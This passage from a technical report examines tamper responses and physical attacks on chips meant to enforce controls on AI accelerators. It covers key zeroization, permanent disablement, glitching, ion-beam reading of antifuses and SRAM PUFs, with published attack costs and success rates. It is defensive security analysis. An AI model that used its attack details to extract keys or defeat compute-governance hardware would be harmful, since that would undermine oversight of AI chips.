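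OpenTitan's response is also temporary. Its life-cycle controller tracks whether a chip is in testing, production or retirement, and the controller's *Theory of Operation* explains that an escalation wipes the contents of the key manager and disables the chip only until the next power cycle. The root key remains in one-time-programmable memory, so the attacker can switch the chip back on and try again. An attack with a 1% chance of beating the alarm on each attempt would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

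A permanent count of alarms would limit the number of attempts. OpenTitan already limits changes of life-cycle state this way. It allows 24, including failed attempts, and records each attempt before checking the requester's code. But if a chip counted alarms in the same way, false alarms would gradually use up its allowance.

Caliptra also separates temporary erasure from permanent retirement. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes registers that hold working copies of the secrets stored in fuses. The hardware clears these registers when the chip enters debug mode, which lets engineers inspect its internal state, but the fuses keep their contents. A separate scrap state permanently disables the chip. Someone has to request it while a dedicated pin is active, and CHIPS Alliance specifies that it is not a security countermeasure. Neither design, as documented,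 permanently disables a chip in response to a tamper alarm.

### Erasing each kind of memory

**Registers** hold the few values a circuit is using, and hardware can overwrite them in a clock cycle or so. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's encryption engine a command that fills its key registers with pseudo-random data. Random data is safer than zeros because writing zeros would change exactly as many bits as there are ones in the key, and the power drawn could reveal that number.

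**Static memory (SRAM)** is larger, and a simple circuit clears it word by word. Clearing a megabyte in 8-byte words takes about 131,000 cycles, or 0.13 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second. Cutting the power is less reliable because the leftover data, called remanence, fades gradually, and more slowly in the cold. A value that stays in the same cells for years can also age their transistors unevenly, so the cells tend to power up with the old value. Designers counter this by periodically moving or inverting stored keys.

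The main memory in an accelerator's package takes even longer to erase. Petrie and Aarne give an H100's memory bandwidth as roughly 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting its 80 gigabytes would take about 27 milliseconds. During that time, the chip would need far more power than a small backup source could supply.

**Flash memory** stores bits as electric charge trapped in insulated cells. Erasing a cell removes most of the charge, but sensitive equipment may detect what remains. Microchip's PolarFire field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture, store their configuration in flash. Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* describes repeated cycles of erasing and programming, intended to make the remaining charge undetectable. The chip then verifies the result and repeats the cycles until verification succeeds.

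Zeroization takes time, so an attacker might cut the power partway through. PolarFire chips therefore set a flag before they begin and check it at every start. If the flag is still set, the chip resumes or restarts the erasure. Microchip states that zeroization therefore always runs to completion, but this assumes that someone switches the chip on again. An attacker who cuts the power and then examines the unpowered flash cells in a laboratory avoids the check.

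**One-time-programmable memory** cannot return to its blank state, but hardware can erase a key by writing all the bits that are still blank, which destroys the pattern of written and unwritten bits that made up the key. Caliptra's controller normally rejects a second write to the same location because it could damage the memory, but version 2.1 makes an exception for zeroization. According to Caliptra's *Zeroization Programmer's Guide*, the controller can overwrite an area that the factory has already written and locked if the chip's designer enabled this for that area. Whoever provisions the chip starts the process by command.

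The H100 would need something similar to erase the identity key in its fuses, since clearing its registers would remove only the working copies. The new writes would also have to look the same as the old ones under a microscope, or an attacker could still work out the original pattern.

### Erasing a key to erase the data

A device that encrypts everything it stores can make all of it unreadable by erasing one key. Overwriting a 10-terabyte drive at 5 gigabytes per second takes more than half an hour, whereas erasing a 256-bit key means overwriting only 32 bytes. Without the key, an attacker faces about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so the encrypted data can safely stay on the drive.

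Cloud providers already have a commercial reason to want this. They often destroy old drives because they cannot be sure that a drive has deleted its key. CHIPS Alliance publishes the OCP L.O.C.K. specification, which aims to give providers enough confidence in the deletion to reuse the drives.

Erasing a key does not protect the data if another copy of the key exists, if the key was predictable, or if the device ever stored the data unencrypted. An accelerator's main memory is usually unencrypted, because it sits inside the package and chip makers have treated the package as sufficient protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take roughly 11% of its computing power, although dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently. An attacker who reaches unencrypted memory while a model is loaded can try to read the model's weights even after the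 chip has erased its keys.

### Erasing keys, wiping firmware and disabling the chip

Protecting a chip's secrets is a different aim from preventing its use. O'Gara and colleagues point out that protecting secrets is easier, because a device can delete information more easily than it can destroy a chip's ability to function.

| Response | What it stops | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the identity key | Attestation, and the delivery of confidential data that depends on it | A new identity from the manufacturer, or a copy of the key made earlier |
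| Wipe the firmware or its decryption key | Normal start-up | A working copy of the firmware that the chip will run |
| Disable the chip | All computation | Repair of the damaged circuits |

An accelerator without its identity key can still multiply matrices. Unless the firmware checked for the key before allowing any work, the owner could still train a model on the accelerator, though they could no longer rent it out for confidential computing. Losing the key may therefore not matter to an owner who is trying to escape a licence.

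Wiping only the installed copy of the firmware does not solve this, even though a modern accelerator cannot start without firmware, because the owner can load another copy. Firmware is normally the same on every chip of a model, and the manufacturer distributes it widely so that customers can install updates. If the chip also erases the key that decrypts the firmware, the owner needs an unencrypted copy and a way to make the chip run it.

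Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated adversary would need only one such copy to unlock all of its devices, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting the firmware under a different key for every chip would not help, because every version decrypts to the same code. The signature check at start-up would still be an obstacle, but an attacker with the chip on a lab bench may be able to bypass it by glitching the chip.

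The wipe therefore has to remove something that the chip needs and that is different on every chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest tuned coefficients, and O'Gara and colleagues mention the calibration constants of the chip's input and output circuits. These settings compensate for small manufacturing differences, and fast connections may not work without them. A set leaked from one chip would be of little use on another.

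This is better than wiping common firmware, but it works only if the owner cannot copy the settings beforehand or measure them again afterwards. An owner might record them while the chip is running normally, before touching the enclosure. If the factory's tuning procedure leaked, owners could use it to restore every wiped chip, just as they could use leaked firmware. Neither group reports testing how well an accelerator runs with missing or approximate settings.

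O'Gara and colleagues also propose building part of an accelerator from reconfigurable circuits, as in an FPGA, and deleting the configuration after tampering. This turns a function into information that the chip can erase. This approach has the same weakness as firmware if all chips share one configuration.

The effect of zeroization on Microchip's PolarFire chips depends on which data is erased. Microchip's *Zeroization* describes two modes. "Like New" destroys the customer's data and keys and leaves a chip that anyone can program again. "Non Recoverable" also destroys the factory's keys, certificate and other data, leaving the chip permanently unable to do anything except supply a certificate of the erasure. This certificate includes the chip's serial number, a digest of the erased memory and a number chosen by the person requesting it, which prevents anyone from presenting an old certificate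 as new. A regulator would want "Non Recoverable", and could use the certificate to check an owner's claim to have retired a chip. But PolarFire chips are not AI accelerators, and an equivalent for an accelerator would need factory data that its owner could not replace.

### Power for a chip that is switched off

Sensors and erasure circuits need power even while a chip spends weeks in shipping and months in a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering them with a battery inside the enclosure. A small battery is enough if the sensors draw little current. A monitoring circuit that draws 10 microamps would take more than 11 years to drain a one-amp-hour battery, ignoring the battery's own losses. At 1 milliamp, the same battery would last about six weeks.

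Batteries wear out, but if engineers can reach them to replace them, an intruder can remove them too. O'Gara and colleagues propose layers of batteries. Removing the large outer battery would start a timer powered by a smaller one inside. If nobody restored power within the time needed for maintenance, the timer would trigger the tamper response.

The inner supply also has to finish the erasure if everything else fails. A capacitor can do this for small secrets. The energy it releases as its voltage falls from V₁ to V₂ is:

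E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

A one-millifarad capacitor that falls from 3.3 to 1.8 volts releases about 3.8 millijoules, enough to run a circuit drawing a tenth of a watt for 38 milliseconds. That is ample time to erase registers and a megabyte of static memory, but it may be too short to scrub flash repeatedly.

The designer must also decide what happens when the last battery runs down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest treating a complete loss of power as tampering. An attacker then gains nothing by waiting for the battery to die, but an accelerator left in storage eventually erases itself. The alternative is to let the protection lapse, which leaves any key stored in on-die fuses unprotected. Keys that a chip rebuilds from a PUF avoid part of this problem because they are absent when the power is off.

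### Permanent disablement

For rules that restrict future use, Petrie and Aarne list three possible ways to disable an accelerator permanently, all as proposals:

- **Antifuses.** The designer would scatter thousands or millions of antifuse bits across the die, and the chip would work only while they had the right values. An alarm would write them all. This requires a new chip design.
- **Overvoltage.** Capacitors charged during normal operation would send an excessive voltage into critical circuits. Petrie and Aarne think this could suit existing accelerators because it does not require changes to the main die.
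- **Nanothermite.** A thin reactive layer on the die would generate enough heat to destroy it. They describe this as more experimental.

A University of Vermont team demonstrated overvoltage on a smaller scale, with help from the chip company Marvell. Harper reports in *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* that the team built a PUF that can destroy itself in two ways. In one, the current pushes metal atoms out of place until connections break. In the other, the voltage breaks down the insulation in the transistors. The team showed the circuit on a test chip made with a 3-nanometre process, which is at least as advanced as those used for current accelerators.

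The Vermont circuit erases the encryption key very thoroughly by attacking the lines connected to it. Unlike OpenTitan's wipe, it leaves nothing to recover at the next power-up. But Harper does not report a test on a complete processor, and losing the key would stop a processor only if it could not work without that key. The circuit also needs an alarm to trigger it and power when the alarm goes off.

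Tests of physical destruction on a GPU had mixed results. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at Security BSides Las Vegas, Mehmet (2025) describes eight trials of small explosive charges on NVIDIA's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. Mehmet concludes that the method is effective when the charge is properly positioned. The better results support this, but eight trials with different arrangements cannot establish how reliable any one arrangement is. He did not connect the charge to a tamper sensor, leaving that for future work.

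Explosives would subject every data centre that used them to licensing, transport and safety requirements, and a false alarm could injure someone. Their advantage over erasure is that a shattered die is very hard to repair or read. Blown antifuses or damaged power circuits might leave other parts of the die intact, and a well-equipped attacker could search those parts for secrets or try to bypass the damage.

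### False alarms

The more drastic the response, the rarer false alarms have to be. Suppose each accelerator has one false alarm per 1,000 years on average. That sounds negligible, but the expected number across N accelerators in T years is:

NT/1,000

With 100,000 accelerators, this comes to 100 false alarms a year. About 25 would occur during a 90-day training run that uses all of them. If the response is a reset, the operator may lose some minutes of work each time. If the response destroys the chip, the operator loses 100 accelerators a year to false alarms. To reduce that to one a year, each accelerator would have to average 100,000 years between false alarms.

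Such a low rate would also be difficult to prove before deployment. If a manufacturer tests sensors for n device-years without a false alarm, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per device-year. Showing that the rate is no higher than one per 1,000 device-years would take about 3,000 device-years of testing, for example 3,000 accelerators tested for a year without a false alarm. Showing that it is no higher than one per 100,000 device-years would take about 300,000.

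Averages also don't show the worst case. A cooling failure or a power dip could disturb every accelerator in a hall at once, and sensors with the same thresholds might then all trigger together.

Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most isolated errors. If two independent sensors each raised one false alarm a year, their false alarms would occur within a second of each other about once in 16 million years. Real sensors are less independent, because heat or a bad power supply can affect both. The requirement also helps the attacker, who then has to defeat only one sensor.

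The device could instead respond in stages. It would erase its working keys at the first alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and destroy the root key or the chip only if the disturbance continued or the owner failed to explain it. This works against a slow intrusion through an enclosure. But it gives the attacker more time, and anyone who could cut the backup power during the delay would keep both the chip and the root key.

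## Protecting the die against decapping, probing and glitching

If an alarm has no power, or an attack disturbs none of its sensors, the die has to protect its keys without help from an enclosure. Much of what engineers know about defending silicon comes from smartcards, which have always had to do this because a bank card has no room for a battery or a steel case.

### Classes of attack

Engineers usually classify physical attacks by how much of the chip the attacker disturbs. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and works through the chip's pins or surroundings. A semi-invasive attack opens the package but does not touch the wiring on the die. An invasive attack touches, cuts or removes that wiring.

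| Technique | Class | What the attacker learns or changes | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power analysis | Non-invasive | Learns a key from variations in power use or radio emissions | Electronics-lab instruments | Yes |
| Voltage or electromagnetic glitching | Non-invasive | Makes the chip skip an instruction or misread a value | Low-cost pulse electronics | Usually |
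| Decapping | First step of the attacks below | Gains access to the die | Chemical or mechanical tools | Usually, in skilled hands |
| Laser glitching | Semi-invasive | Causes an error at a chosen spot | Laser and microscope | Usually |
| Optical probing | Semi-invasive | Observes transistors switching | Infrared failure-analysis microscope | Usually |
| Microprobing | Invasive | Reads or forces signals on internal wires | Probing station with fine needles | Often |
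| Ion-beam editing | Invasive | Cuts or adds connections | Focused ion beam workstation | Often |
| Imaging layer by layer | Invasive | Learns the circuit layout and the contents of some memories | Polishing or etching tools, electron microscope | No |

The boundaries vary between authors. For instance, Best (2024), in *Hardware Security Conference Keynote Content*, counts all glitching as semi-invasive. Best, who works for the chip company Rambus, advises designers to block cheap attacks so that an adversary has to use slow, expensive ones. He accepts that no design can prevent all reverse engineering, only the quick and affordable kind.

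Outsiders with small budgets can now rent the most advanced attack tools by the hour, as Anderson points out in *Tamper Resistance*. IBM once divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and expected only the last group to have such tools.

### Why a decapped chip is not yet a broken one

Chip makers routinely open their own products to find out why they failed, and textbooks on semiconductor testing describe how. An attacker who opens a chip this way sees the outermost layer of wiring or the bare back of the silicon. The key is stored as a pattern of bits in cells less than a micrometre across, under several layers of metal. To read it, the attacker has to find the right memory, work out the order of the bits and, if the chip encrypts them, reconstruct the circuit that decrypts them.

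If the chip still works, the attacker can instead wait for it to use the key. Attackers usually microprobe the bus, the wires that carry data between a processor and its memory. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a recording from a single bus line is enough to reconstruct a key for common ciphers such as AES, unless the circuit disguises its calculations. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the key its own short path from the memory to the encryption circuit.

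If an attacker takes the chip apart while it is switched off, its shields, sensors and glitch detectors cannot react, so the key's protection depends only on how the chip stores it.

### Shields and the back of the die

In 1995, the chip maker STM began covering its smartcard chips with a sensor line that zigzags through the top layer of metal. The chip tests the line at power-up and overwrites its keys if it finds a break or a short circuit. Other makers used several lines, some carrying real signals, so an attacker who cuts those must also repair them.

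A focused ion beam (FIB) workstation, which scans charged atoms across a sample, can make such repairs and also works as a microscope. Anderson considers it straightforward to use one to get through an unpowered shield, because the operator can make a contact between the sensor lines without damaging them. Some makers add coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride, which make the operator work more slowly to avoid a damaging build-up of charge.

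A shield in the top metal layer also protects only one side of the die. AI accelerators usually sit face down in the package, with their wiring towards the circuit board and the back of the silicon towards the cooler. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an attacker can observe the transistors from behind with a microscope, or disturb them with a laser pulse, without touching the shield.

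Designers can cover the back of the die with an opaque layer and add circuits that check whether the layer is still there. On an accelerator, a thin metal film would let the heat through, but it would have to withstand years of heating and cooling.

Light sensors on the die can detect an opened package or a laser pulse. They work better against laser glitching than against optical probing. A laser can disturb a transistor only if the silicon absorbs some of its light, and a silicon sensor absorbs that light too. Optical probing often uses wavelengths of around 1,300 nanometres, which silicon barely absorbs, so the sensors barely detect them. A laser focused on a small spot may also miss every sensor.

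### The RP2350 challenge

Chip makers rarely publish successful attacks on their products, but in August 2024 the British computer maker Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could retrieve a secret from its new RP2350. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, antifuse memory for keys, glitch detectors and a coprocessor that checks for signs of interference and adds random delays.

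Nobody won within the first month. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the contest to the end of the year. It received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes these entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company it had hired to test the chip.

| Attacker | Class and equipment | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
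| Aedan Cullen | Non-invasive; control of one power supply | Debugging access despite settings that forbid it | New chip revision |
| Marius Muench | Non-invasive; voltage glitch | Unsigned code ran | Optional setting; new revision |
| Kévin Courdesses | Semi-invasive; custom-built laser system | Unsigned code passed the signature check | New revision |
| Hextree | Non-invasive; two electromagnetic glitches | Protected memory stayed readable | Optional setting, at the cost of USB updates; new revision |
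| IOActive | Invasive; focused ion beam | Antifuse bits, read in combined pairs | Advice on storing secrets |

Three of the five attacks did not require opening the package. The attacks were still difficult. Muench described several months of work with many dead ends, and Courdesses had to make technical compromises to keep the laser system within a limited budget.

About a year after launch, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip that blocks the four glitching attacks. The company changed the chip's boot ROM and some of its wiring, then withdrew its remaining stock of the old version. Chips already in customers' products keep the old circuits. The revision does not stop attackers from reading the antifuses, because that requires storing keys in a different way.

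### How readable fuses and antifuses are

A blown fuse leaves a gap or an altered strip in a conductor, which an attacker can see with an electron microscope after removing the layers above it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) therefore proposes using a PUF instead of storing a root key in fuses.

A written antifuse differs from a blank one only by a tiny breakdown in a thin insulating film, which ordinary images do not show. Synopsys, which designed the antifuse memory in the RP2350, advertised the memory's contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack.

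However, the breakdown in a written cell conducts electricity. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) at the security company IOActive detected this by using a FIB as a microscope, at a low beam current. Charge from the beam drained away through written cells but stayed on blank ones, so the two differed in brightness. Engineers already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to find faults in chips.

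In the version that the team demonstrated, each spot in the image stands for two neighbouring cells, and it is bright if either holds a 1. If one cell of every pair is blank, the image gives the key directly. If both cells hold key bits, some uncertainty remains. A dark spot, expected for a quarter of random pairs, means two zeros, while a bright one leaves three possibilities. For a random 128-bit key packed into 64 pairs, the remaining uncertainty averages:

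64 × ¾ × log₂3 ≈ 76 bits

Most attackers could not search that many possibilities, so how the key is arranged in memory matters. Zonenberg and colleagues expect that the neighbouring cells will often be blank, or that the remaining search will be manageable.

A FIB workstation costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the team found one at a university for about $200 an hour, or $400 to $600 with an operator. They estimate that developing the attack on practice chips would take one to two weeks, and each target chip would then take one to two days. Two eight-hour days with an operator would cost roughly $6,400 to $9,600. A shield gives little protection because the attacker has already removed it and most of the wiring.

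The immediate remedy is to store the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell. Every pair then contains exactly one 1, and all the spots look the same. An attacker could probably get around this by disconnecting the decoy cells with the FIB, although the team had not tested it. Raspberry Pi therefore also recommends spreading a secret over a much larger block of cells and hashing the block to get the key. A single misread bit then changes the hash completely. If an attacker misreads one bit in a thousand, the chance of reading 128 bits without error is about 88%, but for 4,096 bits it is under 2%. An attacker who knows which readings are doubtful can still try the alternatives.

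Zonenberg and colleagues advise chip designers to encrypt the stored key with a circuit outside the memory. An attacker then has to reverse-engineer that circuit as well, which is much harder. But the circuit is normally the same on every chip of a model, so an attacker needs to reverse-engineer it only once. Designers can make part of the secret unique to each device by splitting it between the circuit, the memory and a PUF. Best warns that even this achieves little if the processor that uses the key is vulnerable, since an attacker may be able to make it leak the decrypted key.

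These findings do not show how easily the keys on an AI accelerator can be read. NVIDIA says the H100's identity key is in fuses, but engineers often use "fuse" for both kinds of memory, so the key could be in either. IOActive tested only one antifuse design, on a 40-nanometre process, but expected the method to work on others.

### Glitch detectors

A glitch detector is a small circuit that monitors the chip for electrical disturbances. The RP2350 has four, each of which compares two storage elements that should always match and resets the chip if they do not.

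IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) measured how often voltage glitches could disrupt a simple program undetected. With the glitch detectors at their lowest setting, which effectively turns them off, the best success rate was almost 14%. The next setting protected no better, and the one above it cut the rate to almost 7%. At the highest setting, the rate fell to about 0.00016%, or one success in 625,000 attempts.

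At 30 attempts a second, this still gave one success in under six hours on average. But the testers had written the target program themselves, and it signalled exactly when to apply the glitch. They had also removed components that smooth the chip's power supply. IOActive thinks an attack on a real product with additional software checks might take months.

The contest showed how attackers can avoid the detectors. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for a 150-megahertz clock, but the USB start-up code runs on a slower one. The detectors also measure only at certain points on the die, so an electromagnetic pulse can cause an error elsewhere. Cullen's attack used a power supply that the detectors did not monitor. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how effective the detectors are.

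An accelerator would need detectors at many more points, or a small, well-monitored area for its root of trust. Its voltage also dips when thousands of cores start work together, because the current can change by hundreds of amperes. Detectors sensitive enough to catch an attack might then reset the chip during normal work, so the root of trust would benefit from a separate, steadier supply.

### Repeated checks and random timing

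Another defence is to make one error insufficient. If an attack needs k separate glitches during the same start-up, with probabilities of success p₁ to pₖ, its overall chance of success is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Random delays make glitches even less likely to work. If a check may occur at any of 100 moments and the attacker has to guess which, each glitch becomes 100 times less likely to work, and a pair of glitches 10,000 times less likely.

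The security processor in Microsoft's Xbox One, a 2013 games console, had defences of this kind. It ran a small, heavily reviewed start-up program with random delays, memory protection and no debugging connection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* (2026) describes how the researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated these defences with two voltage glitches. One stopped the processor from turning on its memory protection, and the other made it run the attacker's code. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both worked about once in 10,000 attempts.

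If each attempt took a second, 10,000 attempts would take less than three hours. Finding the right settings took far longer and required up to millions of restarts. Gaasedelen used power consumption and other signals to work out what the processor was doing, which weakened the protection that random delays provided. Hextree likewise found that measurements could reveal the RP2350's delays.

The attack gives full control of the console and access to its decrypted firmware. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because the vulnerable code is part of the silicon. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that the attack affects only the original model. The defences outlasted the console's commercial life. That may be enough for a games company, but an accelerator's identity key could protect data that stays valuable for decades.

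Adding checks does not always fix the underlying weakness. In 2020, researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, used a single laser fault to break one of Microchip's secure elements, which are chips designed to protect keys. They broke its successor with two faults in 2021. Microchip then released another revision, and *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) presented three new vulnerabilities in it. The weakness was in the memory, but all the versions had the same hardware and differed only in their built-in code.

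Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of security blocks, which would take redundancy much further. The benefit depends on what happens after a failed glitch. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and each attempt on a block has a 1% chance of success. If the attacker keeps every success and can move on to the remaining blocks, about 100,000 attempts are enough. If one failure resets all the blocks, the attacker has to defeat all 1,000 in a row, which is practically impossible.

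Petrie suggests glitch detectors that cancel a block's remaining usage allowance, and random timing so that one disturbance cannot affect many blocks in the same way. To prevent the attacker from keeping partial progress, a detected attack on one block would also have to cancel the other blocks' allowances, but then a false alarm in any block could stop the whole accelerator. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the die with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

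### Masking against power analysis

Power analysis extracts keys by measuring a circuit's power consumption, which depends slightly on the data it processes. In 1998, Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to do this, and smartcard makers had to redesign their products. An attack on a modern AES circuit often takes hundreds of thousands or millions of measurements, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025).

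Masking splits every sensitive value x into n random-looking shares:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when two bits differ. The chip chooses all but one share at random and calculates the last so that the equation holds. Anyone who learns fewer than n shares learns nothing about x, so masking also protects against a probing needle on a single bus line.

An attacker has to combine information about all the shares, which multiplies the noise in the measurements. As a rough guide, if noise makes an unmasked attack take 100 measurements, two shares raise this to about 10,000 and three to a million. This assumes each share affects power consumption independently. If a circuit accidentally combines two shares, even for a fraction of a clock cycle, much of the protection can disappear.

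Raspberry Pi tested masking in a second contest, which began in July 2025 with a prize of $20,000. Its AES software combines masking with a random order of operations. When nobody had won after almost six months, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) announced that contestants could attack a version without the randomisation, and the company later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. The company's own analysis could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones but could not significantly narrow down an ordinary key. This is encouraging, although a well-funded laboratory might not spend months on an attack for $20,000, and might not publish a successful one.

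A chip can also limit how many measurements an attacker can collect. If it uses its root key only once per start and a restart takes ten seconds, collecting a million measurements takes almost four months. Best recommends that a chip authenticate the other party before using its secrets, so that an attacker cannot repeatedly make it process chosen data. Neither measure prevents glitching, which may need to succeed only once.

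### Do small features and complex packages protect AI chips?

Petrie argues that AI accelerators are hard to edit because features on processes below 7 nanometres are smaller than most common FIB tools can resolve. This holds for the finest wiring. The narrowest wires on a 5-nanometre process are roughly 30 nanometres apart from centre to centre, and Anderson puts the precision of ion-beam deposition at a few tens of nanometres, so an operator who tried to connect to one wire could easily damage its neighbour. But wires in the upper layers are much wider, so a designer gets this protection only by keeping sensitive signals in the lower layers.

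Small features also hinder optical probing. The smallest spot that a microscope can resolve is roughly:

d = λ/(2NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how sharply the lens can focus. Light of 1,300 nanometres and a specialised lens with an NA of 3 give a spot about 220 nanometres across. That spot would cover about a seventh of an antifuse cell on the RP2350, but nearly two static memory cells on a 5-nanometre process. An attacker probing the 5-nanometre memory would see mixed signals from neighbouring cells and would need repeated measurements to separate them.

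Key storage may not shrink as much as the rest of the chip. The RP2350's antifuse cells partly use the same thick insulation as its input and output circuits, because the cells have to withstand the voltage used to write them. If an accelerator's cells need similar insulation, they will be easier targets than its logic.

Failure-analysis tools also improve with each generation, because chip makers have to find faults in their products. Some FIB instruments use helium or xenon instead of the usual gallium, and helium beams can be much finer than gallium beams. Some new processes route power through metal on the back of the die, which blocks optical access. This also makes it harder for manufacturers to find faults, so the industry has a strong reason to develop tools that work despite the metal.

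Many metal layers and a large die mainly make the key harder to find and reach. The RP2350's antifuse memory occupies about 1.4% of its die. A memory of the same size would occupy about 0.01% of the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. However, memory has a regular pattern that stands out in an image, and an attacker who finds it on one chip knows where it is on other chips of the same design.

Stacked packaging protects a die only if another part of the stack covers it. The H100's memory stacks sit beside the GPU die, so the back of that die still faces the cooler. AMD's MI300 accelerators place compute dies on top of other dies, which makes the lower ones harder to reach. Petrie suggests putting security circuits in covered locations like these, including the logic layer at the bottom of a memory stack.

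None of this prevents glitching, because a voltage or electromagnetic pulse affects a whole region of the chip. Ledger's *Is your smartphone's hardware safe* describes a test on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre process. Researchers gained the processor's highest level of control by applying electromagnetic pulses during start-up. Each attempt took about a second and succeeded 0.1% to 1% of the time, according to Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300*, so success would take about two to 17 minutes on average.

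MediaTek replied that such attacks were outside the security goals of a consumer chip. It cannot change the start-up code in existing phones, but VPNCentral's *MediaTek Dimensity 7300 flaw can expose Android PINs and wallet data* (2026) reports that the company gave phone makers other measures to make the attack harder.

### From microcontrollers to accelerators

Of these attacks, glitching is the most likely to work on AI accelerators too. Even on a large chip, an attacker only has to control the small processor that starts first, which is why the Xbox One and MediaTek attacks succeeded. The H100 has several such processors. TSMC makes it on a process closely related to that of the MediaTek chip Ledger tested, so small features alone are unlikely to protect it. But MediaTek did not design its chip to resist glitching, so the test is weak evidence about an accelerator that was designed to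 do so.

The results on antifuses are harder to apply to accelerators. The physical effect should exist on any antifuse that conducts after writing, but nobody appears to have published a reading from an accelerator's key memory. Researchers who extracted attestation keys from server processors in 2025 tapped the memory connection outside the package, which was much easier than opening the die. The lack of published attacks on accelerator dies may therefore mean only that researchers have found easier targets.

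Accelerators are also far more expensive to practice on. Ruining 20 RP2350s costs about $22, whereas ruining 20 accelerators at an illustrative $30,000 each costs $600,000. That would deter a university group or a small company. But an attacker learning to image the key memory does not need working chips, because a failed card still contains its fuses. To make practice more expensive, a regulator or manufacturer would have to control what happens to broken accelerators as well as working ones.

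## Deriving a key from a physically unclonable function at power-up

Fuses and antifuses hold a key even when the chip is broken or switched off. A chip that rebuilds its key from a PUF at each power-up has no stored key pattern to read, so an attacker has to attack the chip while it is powered and its sensors and glitch detectors can react.

### What makes a measurement a PUF

A PUF used for keys must give readings that are unique, repeatable and unpredictable. Two chips of the same design must give clearly different readings, and one chip must give nearly the same reading every time. Someone who knows the design and has measured many other chips must still be unable to guess the reading. A serial number is unique and repeatable but easy to guess, while the output of a random number generator is unpredictable but the chip cannot produce it again.

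Engineers measure the first two properties with the fractional Hamming distance, the share of positions in which two strings of bits differ. It should be about 50% between two chips, as for two series of coin tosses, and close to zero between two readings of the same chip, though it never quite reaches zero.

Bellemare lists two further properties. Nobody should be able to build a second device that gives the same responses, and altering the device should change its responses. "Unclonable" refers to the first property and describes only the physical chip. A factory cannot deliberately reproduce a chip's random variations, but anyone who learns the reading can copy it.

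### PUFs that give one key and PUFs that answer challenges

Weak PUFs give a single fixed reading, from which a chip can derive a key. Strong PUFs accept an input, called a challenge, and return a response that depends on both the challenge and the chip. The terms "weak" and "strong" refer to the number of possible challenges, not the level of security.

*Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu et al., 2015) distinguishes weak PUFs from strong ones by how they scale. A weak PUF is an array of separate cells, so doubling its area doubles the number of bits. A strong PUF might accept any 128-bit challenge, about 10³⁸ possibilities, but it computes every response from a limited number of circuit elements. In a typical design, two signals race along paths that the challenge selects, and the response shows which arrived first.

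In a strong PUF, the same elements contribute to many responses, so an attacker who collects enough challenge-response pairs can train a model that predicts the rest. Such modelling attacks have defeated many strong PUFs. They do not work on an array of independent cells, because the value of one cell does not help predict its neighbours. A chip also does not need to output its cell readings to derive a key.

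The distinction is less clear when designers mix the two uses. Strieder, Frisch and Pehl showed that when a chip derives its key from a challenge-response PUF, an attacker can exploit the public challenges and error-correction data even though the responses stay secret. Conversely, a designer may let outsiders query a weak PUF that returns only hashes of its bits. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025) warns that an attacker who controls the queries could map the whole array by comparing hashes, unless each hash includes a fresh random number. An accelerator's root key needs only a weak PUF with no outside queries.

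### How a memory cell chooses its first value

The most common weak PUF uses ordinary static memory (SRAM). Each cell contains two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. They are connected in a loop, so each inverter's output is the other's input and the cell holds its value. Two separate transistors let the chip read and write the cell.

When an SRAM cell powers up, no value has been written to it yet. Its two inverters drive against each other, and the slightly stronger one forces the other into the opposite state. Even if the inverters are designed to be identical, small random differences in their transistors, such as the voltage at which each switches on, give most cells a preferred value. The chip's reading is the pattern of values across thousands of cells.

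A cell with a large mismatch starts the same way almost every time, while electrical noise decides the value of a well-balanced cell. Delvaux and colleagues use a model in which the chance that a cell departs from its preferred value is:

p = Φ(−|v|/σ)

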